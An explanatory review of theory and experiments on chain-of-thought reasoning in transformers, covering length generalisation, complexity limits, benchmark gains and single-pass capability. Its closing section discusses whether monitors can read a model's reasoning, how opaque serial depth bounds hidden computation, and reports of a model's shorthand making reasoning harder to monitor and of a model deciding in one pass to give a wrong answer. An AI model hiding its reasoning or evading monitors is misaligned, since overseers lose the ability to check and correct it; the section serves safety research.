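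Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, propose a general format. Each line of a *Turing program* copies the previous line with a small change, just as each step of a Turing machine changes only a little of its tape. For 27 + 48, the chain is

27+48 → 2h+4i (1,5) → c+e (0,75) → 75

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the digits the model is adding. The model first adds h and i (7 + 8 = 15) and writes a carry of 1 and the digit 5. It then drops the 7 and the 8 and computes 2 + 4 + 1 = 7.

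The model can copy a line of any length by finding the last few tokens it wrote in the previous line and writing the token that came next there. Hou and colleagues encouraged this with a position encoding called Hard-ALiBi, in which some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens, while others attend to the whole text without position information.

| Task | Longest in training | Length tested | Accuracy |
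|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplication by a one-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplication by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Gradient descent for linear regression | 50 data points | 80 data points | 95% |

Transformers trained on random Turing machines also predicted the next state almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than in training. That test covered only single steps, so errors could still accumulate over a full run. Accuracy at long lengths varied with the random starting weights.

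This way of copying fails when a sequence occurs twice. A model that copies 472479 and looks only at the last two tokens it wrote can't tell whether a 2 or a 9 should follow 47. The theorem that transformers can carry out Turing programs therefore assumes that no sequence of n tokens repeats, for some fixed n. This can hold only for texts up to a certain length. With 24 possible tokens, for instance, there are 331,776 sequences of four, so any long enough text must repeat one.

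### Finding the right statement by name

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, prove that gradient descent can learn steps that work on longer problems. Their task is state tracking, written as a series of statements about variables. Working modulo 6, a problem might be

b = a + 2, c = b + 5, d = c + 1, a = 3

and the chain is b = 5, c = 4, d = 5. To write c = 4, the model needs the statements b = 5 and c = b + 5. Both contain b, so attention can find them by name, wherever they are. The feed-forward network then does the addition.

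In the proof, a one-layer transformer first trains on one-step problems, which contain no irrelevant statements, and its feed-forward network learns the arithmetic. It then trains on two-step problems, and its attention learns to select the relevant statements. How much longer a problem it can then solve depends on how strongly its attention concentrates on those statements. Suppose each irrelevant statement gets 1/10,000 as much attention as the two relevant ones combined. A hundred irrelevant statements then take about 1% of the attention, but 10,000 take half. If each got 1/100 as much instead, a hundred would take half.

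In addition modulo 6, only one number can be added to get from any given value to any other. For tasks with this structure, attention concentrates so strongly that the trained model solves problems whose length is the vocabulary size raised to a fixed power below one. If that power were ½, a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens would allow about 100 steps, ignoring constants.

The second task is to track one object as five objects are repeatedly rearranged. Of the 120 possible rearrangements, 24 move the object in position 2 to position 4, for example, so the model can get the right answer while attending to the wrong statement. Training can therefore bring the error close to zero before attention is fully concentrated on the right statement, and the theorem guarantees success only on problems up to twice the training length.

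A random statement has a 1 in 5 chance of being one of these distractors here, compared with 1 in 6 for addition modulo 6, so their number can't fully explain the difference. According to the proof, the feed-forward network also learns very unequal weights for the rearrangement and the current position, because many rearrangements have the same effect on an object. This makes it harder to keep attention balanced between the two relevant statements.

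Self-training removes the limit of twice the training length. A model trained on two-step problems can solve four-step ones, so it can write chains for new four-step problems and train on those. It can then solve eight-step problems, and the length keeps doubling each round until a problem uses every available variable name, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 names. The model needs no outside solutions, because its own chains are almost certain to be correct at the lengths used for training. This result is the first proof that gradient descent can teach a transformer a task outside TC0, assuming TC0 and NC1 differ.

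Models trained on five-step addition modulo 6 were nearly perfect on problems of up to 160 steps. Models trained on five-step rearrangements could handle only somewhat longer problems, but after three rounds of self-training, at 10, 20 and 40 steps, they also reached 160 steps. These models had to continue from their own earlier steps, so errors could accumulate.

The proof simplifies training considerably. The feed-forward network and attention are trained separately, attention can compare only variable names, and each statement is treated as a single unit. The model also has no position encoding, so it can't tie its rule to positions in the training data.

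### What a fixed vocabulary rules out

Longer problems in this proof need more variable names, so the vocabulary has to grow. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the vocabulary stays fixed. Its idealised learner receives all correct chains up to some length and selects a simple transformer that reproduces them. The transformer's weights have finite precision, and its attention can depend on the exact distance between two tokens only when they are close together.

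With a fixed vocabulary and a standard position encoding, this learner can extend its chains to arbitrary lengths only for problems in TC0, however many steps the model writes. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as conjectured, no format with a fixed vocabulary lets the learner track five objects at every length.

The proof uses a programming language called C-RASP, which describes what such transformers can do. Its programs can only read a few nearby tokens and count how many earlier tokens meet a condition. Whether an input token meets a condition depends only on the text up to that token, so the counts for the input stay the same as the chain grows. With three counts and 1,000 input tokens, there are at most about a billion combinations of count values.

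A circuit can compute these counts and look up the final answer in a table prepared in advance. The table needs only polynomially many entries, so the circuit is in TC0. Each entry contains the result of the entire chain, so the chain's length doesn't matter. The chain can't recover information about the order of the input that is missing from the counts.

This doesn't contradict the theorems that transformers with a chain of thought are Turing-complete. Those theorems require only that a suitable setting of the weights exists, and this learner may be unable to find it from short examples. Jiang and colleagues do prove that chains that generalise in length are Turing-complete for inputs made of a single repeated letter. The count of letters fully determines such an input, so a table with one entry per length is enough. They extend the result to all inputs by using a special position encoding,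 which the TC0 limit doesn't cover.

The theorem also rules out only unlimited extrapolation, so a model with a fixed vocabulary could still solve harder problems at, for example, twice its training length.

### Signposts and recorded changes

Kraus and colleagues remove the limit with two changes to the chain. The first gives every input position its own token, which they call a *signpost*. The model can then find a position by matching its signpost, much as Huang, Wen and colleagues' model matches variable names. The vocabulary must grow with the input, but a real model with room for N tokens needs only about N/2 signposts. To prepare the model for longer inputs, they start the numbering at a random signpost each time during training, so that the model learns to use all of them.

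The second change concerns values that the model updates repeatedly. Suppose cell 7 contains A and then changes to B, back to A, and to B again. An ordinary chain lists "7: B", "7: A", "7: B", and the model has to find the latest entry, which transformers don't do reliably on longer texts. A *value-change* chain lists the old value as well:

7: A→B, 7: B→A, 7: A→B

Now the model only has to count arrivals and departures. B has arrived twice and left once, so the cell contains B. A was there at the start, arrived once more and left twice, so the cell no longer contains A.

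With both changes, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at every length. The chain's length is proportional to the machine's running time plus the input's length, which avoids the slowdown of Jiang and colleagues' counter machines.

For parity, recording changes is enough. Ordinary running parities require the model to find the next input bit at each step. Kraus and colleagues' chain instead alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has one more entry than the input has 1s. For 1101, which has three 1s, it is

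even, odd, even, odd

and the last entry is the answer.

They trained six-layer transformers on inputs of up to 30 items and tested them on up to 60. Models using the alternating chain still solved parity at twice the training length, while those using an ordinary chain failed. When tracking five objects, models with signposts alone worked on inputs up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes improved accuracy further. Signposts also helped models evaluate logical formulas. Because these results come from the best three training runs for each format, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer inputs, they show that ordinary training can find weights that extrapolate, but not how often it does.

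## How well do the theorems describe large language models in use?

Most of the experiments so far trained a small transformer on one task. Large language models have dozens of layers, learn from many kinds of text, and answer questions of limited length. To apply the theorems to them, we have to drop several idealisations, some of which make transformers look weaker than they are in practice and others stronger.

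### How the idealisations can mislead

Complexity classes describe what happens as the input grows without limit, while a deployed model has a fixed size and a context window. Impossibility theorems can therefore seem more restrictive than they are in practice, because the length at which a model must fail may be far beyond its window. Possibility theorems may also rely on chains too long to fit in the window. For example, a chain of n³ tokens is polynomial, but for a question of 1,000 tokens it would take a billion tokens, far more than a window of a million could hold.

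The classes also concern the worst case, and typical inputs can be much easier. Suppose a question starts with a number, and each step adds or multiplies by a random digit. On average, one step in 20 multiplies by zero, which makes everything before it irrelevant, so the answer usually depends on only the last few dozen steps, however many there are. But for sequences of rearrangements of five objects, random inputs are about as hard as the worst ones.

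Proofs that suitable weights exist can overstate what a trained model will do, because training may not find those weights. Impossibility proofs don't have this problem, since they rule out all possible weights, including any that training could find.

Assuming hard attention can make transformers look more or less capable than they are. Constructions that use it look more reliable than softmax models would be on long texts, while lower bounds for unique hard attention make counting appear to need longer chains than it does.

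Most theorems also assume greedy decoding, so they ignore the errors that sampling can introduce. When a model samples its tokens, each step carries a small risk of error, which adds up over a long chain. Most of the theorems also ignore the benefit of sampling several chains and taking the most common answer.

Finally, many of the learning theorems assume that the training data contains complete, correct chains that all follow one procedure. Real text skips steps, contains errors and mixes methods, so models probably learn less from it than the theorems suggest. But models can sometimes learn more without such chains than this assumption suggests, because reinforcement learning can find useful chains from final answers alone if the model already succeeds some of the time.

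### Twenty steps and a hundred layers

Suppose a model with 100 layers has to track five objects through 20 rearrangements without writing any intermediate steps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no model with a fixed number of layers can do this for every number of rearrangements, but that doesn't rule out success at 20. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 25 layers are enough for 20 rearrangements, and 100 layers with the right weights could handle about 8.4 million.

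Training can find weights that work at this length. The line that best fits Merrill and Sabharwal's trained models is

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

so six layers, the fewest they tried, can track about 23 rearrangements. The models can't have memorised the answers, because 60 rearrangements form about 4 × 10^35 sequences of length 20. But they trained only on this task, with a label at every position. A language model with 100 layers may never have learned the same procedure.

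The margin is much smaller if the steps don't merge. A model with 100 layers can do only about 100 dependent operations in one pass, so if each step of the task takes three layers, it can do at most 33 steps.

### Five benchmarks

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* tests whether serial depth predicts the benefit of a chain on ordinary benchmarks. The study, from August 2026, assigns five of them to complexity classes and compares direct answers with chains of up to 2,048 tokens. It uses three open-weight models from 2024 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and school science, MATH contains competition problems, and HumanEval asks for short Python functions. The ranges below cover the three models:

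| Benchmark | Assigned class | Direct answer | With a chain | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Hardest in P | 14–40% | 74–94% | +54 to +68 |
| MATH | Hardest in P | 5–32% | 63–87% | +55 to +68 |
| HumanEval | L | 52–74% | 46–85% | −29 to +23 |
| MMLU | TC0 | 69–82% | 71–84% | +2 to +5 |
| ARC-Challenge | TC0 | 82–95% | 86–95% | 0 to +3 |

The pattern fits the theory, but the complexity-class labels are approximate. A complexity class describes a problem whose inputs can grow without limit, whereas GSM8K questions need only two to eight steps. The labels came from matching each benchmark to a type of abstract task, but when another language model classified the questions one by one, its labels often differed.

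Comparisons within a benchmark are more informative. When Qwen-2.5-32B answered GSM8K questions directly, it got 54% right if they needed one calculation and 18% right if they needed four to six. With a chain of thought, it got 98% and 92% right. The benefit remained when the researcher changed the names and numbers in the questions, so the models were not simply recalling answers they had seen.

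Still, questions with more calculations also tend to be longer and easier to misread. The chain gives the model more computation of every kind, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of serial computation from the rest.

The study had predicted that chains would hurt on MMLU and ARC-Challenge by adding noise to questions that fit in one pass. An early version reported large losses there, but they came from a scoring error and disappeared when it was corrected. The scoring program took the first letter from A to D in the response as the answer, so a chain that began by discussing option A counted as choosing A. The only significant loss is on HumanEval, where the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 74% to 46%, and nobody has explained it. Direct answers there could be up to 256 tokens long, so the comparison is between writing code immediately and explaining it first.

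This study cites an earlier meta-analysis of more than 100 papers that found the same broad division, with chains of thought helping mainly on mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, 95% of the gain from them came from questions with an equals sign in the question text or the model's response.

### What newer models solve without visible reasoning

Newer models can do much more before they write anything. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, measured this with a *time horizon*, the time a human needs for problems that the model solves 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes when answering maths problems immediately, and the horizon for new models had been doubling roughly every nine months. The human times are Opus 4.5's estimates of how long each problem would take a typical AIME participant.

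At that rate, the horizon would have reached about seven minutes by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The full range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solves nearly all the problems in the test set. The UK AI Security Institute estimates 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Astra improved greatly on tasks that require serial reasoning, such as following a series of look-ups.

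A task that takes a person half an hour may require few dependent steps. The person may spend most of that time searching for a method that the model recognises at once, or doing calculations one after another that the model can do in parallel. So these results don't show that Astra exceeds any theoretical limit.

Astra's gains in what it can compute in one pass may show how far earlier models were from their limits. After reports that Astra runs some of its layers more than once, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026). If a task has no shortcut, doubling the depth at most doubles the number of steps that fit in one pass. Much of the remaining improvement probably comes from training that makes better use of the layers. This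 is uncertain, because OpenAI has not published the architecture. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026) notes that the company's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

### Other reasons a chain might help

Besides adding serial computation, a chain can help a model recall facts, because writing down one relevant fact can help it recall others. If this were the main benefit, chains should help a great deal on tests of knowledge, and supplying the facts in the prompt should remove the gain. The small gains on MMLU suggest that chains help little with recall there, at least for multiple-choice questions, where the options may prompt the right memory.

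A longer response also gives the model room to try several methods and check its work. Many short, independent attempts can provide some of the same benefit. If 20 attempts of 100 tokens each, followed by a vote, did as well as a single chain of 2,000 tokens, the task would not need a long series of dependent steps.

The third possibility is that chains help because they resemble the training text. Textbooks and websites usually work through a problem before giving the answer, so a model is trained much more on predicting the next line of a solution than on answering immediately. Prystawski and colleagues' result on local training data is one version of this explanation. Changing the names and numbers in GSM8K doesn't test it, since the form of the solution stays just as familiar. A better test is to train the model on many direct answers, with labels for intermediate results if necessary,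 and see how much of the gap between direct answers and chains closes.

An experiment could isolate the effect of serial depth by comparing two questions that are otherwise similar. For example, the model could be given a random table that assigns a next entry to each entry. In one question, it must start at a given entry and follow eight links in a row. In the other, it must look up eight separate entries and name the result that comes first alphabetically. Both require eight look-ups, and neither requires outside knowledge or much search. If the chain helps mainly by allowing serial computation, it should help more with the first question, and models with more layers should need it less. Replacing the chain with the same number of blank tokens would show how much of the gain comes from extra positions alone.

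These explanations can all be partly true. Even when a task provably needs serial steps, some of the gain from a chain of thought may come from something else. A chain can also help a lot on a task that doesn't need serial steps.

### Must hard reasoning be readable?

Some writers on AI safety use the theorems to argue that people will be able to supervise advanced models by reading their chains. *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research* (sevdeawesome, 2024) suggests that models "will have trouble hiding reasoning from us" because they must write out intermediate results. The post overstates the theory in places, for instance by claiming that a single forward pass cannot compute XOR, the parity of two bits. This is true of Malach's linear predictors but not of transformers.

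Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give a more careful version, based on an argument by Korbak and colleagues. Spelled out in full, the inference needs four premises:

1. The task takes more dependent steps than the model can do before it writes the next token.
2. Written tokens are the only route from the last layers back to the first.
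3. The reasoning that people want to catch is part of what the model has to write out.
4. People can understand what the tokens mean.

The theorems support the first premise for some tasks. One example, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is planning when actions have uncertain results, which low-depth circuits can't do in general if widely believed conjectures hold. But such results concern plans of unlimited size. They don't establish how long a plan can get before it is too long for a particular model, and Astra's results suggest that this limit is moving.

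The architecture determines whether a model has another route back to the first layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with *opaque serial depth*, the longest series of simple operations between one readable token and the next. Multiplying two numbers counts as one operation, and adding 1,024 numbers counts as ten because a circuit can add them in pairs. Google's Gemma 3 27B has an opaque serial depth of at most 11,662. If a model fed 1,000 unreadable continuous thoughts back into itself, one per pass, before its next readable token, its depth would be about 1,000 times that of a single pass.

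The depth figures depend on which operations are treated as simple, and they don't measure the number of reasoning steps. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of at most 4,490. Redwood Research allows a gate to perform any operation on two 32-bit numbers and gets 1,954, or about 75 for each of the model's 26 layers. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest part of the depth comes from repeatedly normalising groups of 16 numbers, which can hardly be hidden reasoning. The measure is most useful for detecting large changes. Redwood Research expects the depth of ordinary transformers to double only every three to four years if past trends continue.

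Looped models are harder to classify. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, notes that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, as extra layers would, and does not by itself suppress the visible chain. The comparison with extra layers holds if the computation for each token starts afresh. But in some designs, early loops at one token can use vectors that late loops stored at previous tokens. The chain of hidden steps then grows with the length of the text, even if the model loops only a few times per token.

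The third premise can fail on an easy task. A model may need only a few steps to decide to give a wrong answer, and those steps fit in one forward pass even when the rest of the work requires a long chain of thought.

The theorems hold whatever the tokens mean to people, so readability is a separate assumption. One reason to expect readable chains is that models first learn to imitate human text, so they tend to use words in their ordinary senses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning weakens this argument by rewarding chains for being useful, whether or not people can follow them. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), the paper version of Redwood Research's proposal, recommends reporting depth alongside direct tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, because the depth measure doesn't change if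 a model's chains become garbled during training.

Evidence from recent models is mixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models that needed a chain to solve a task struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor. But *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that Astra developed its own shorthand for the rules of unfamiliar games. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The company found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that Astra may be able to evade monitoring mainly on tasks that need less reasoning. The theorems give no reason to expect a written trace on those tasks.
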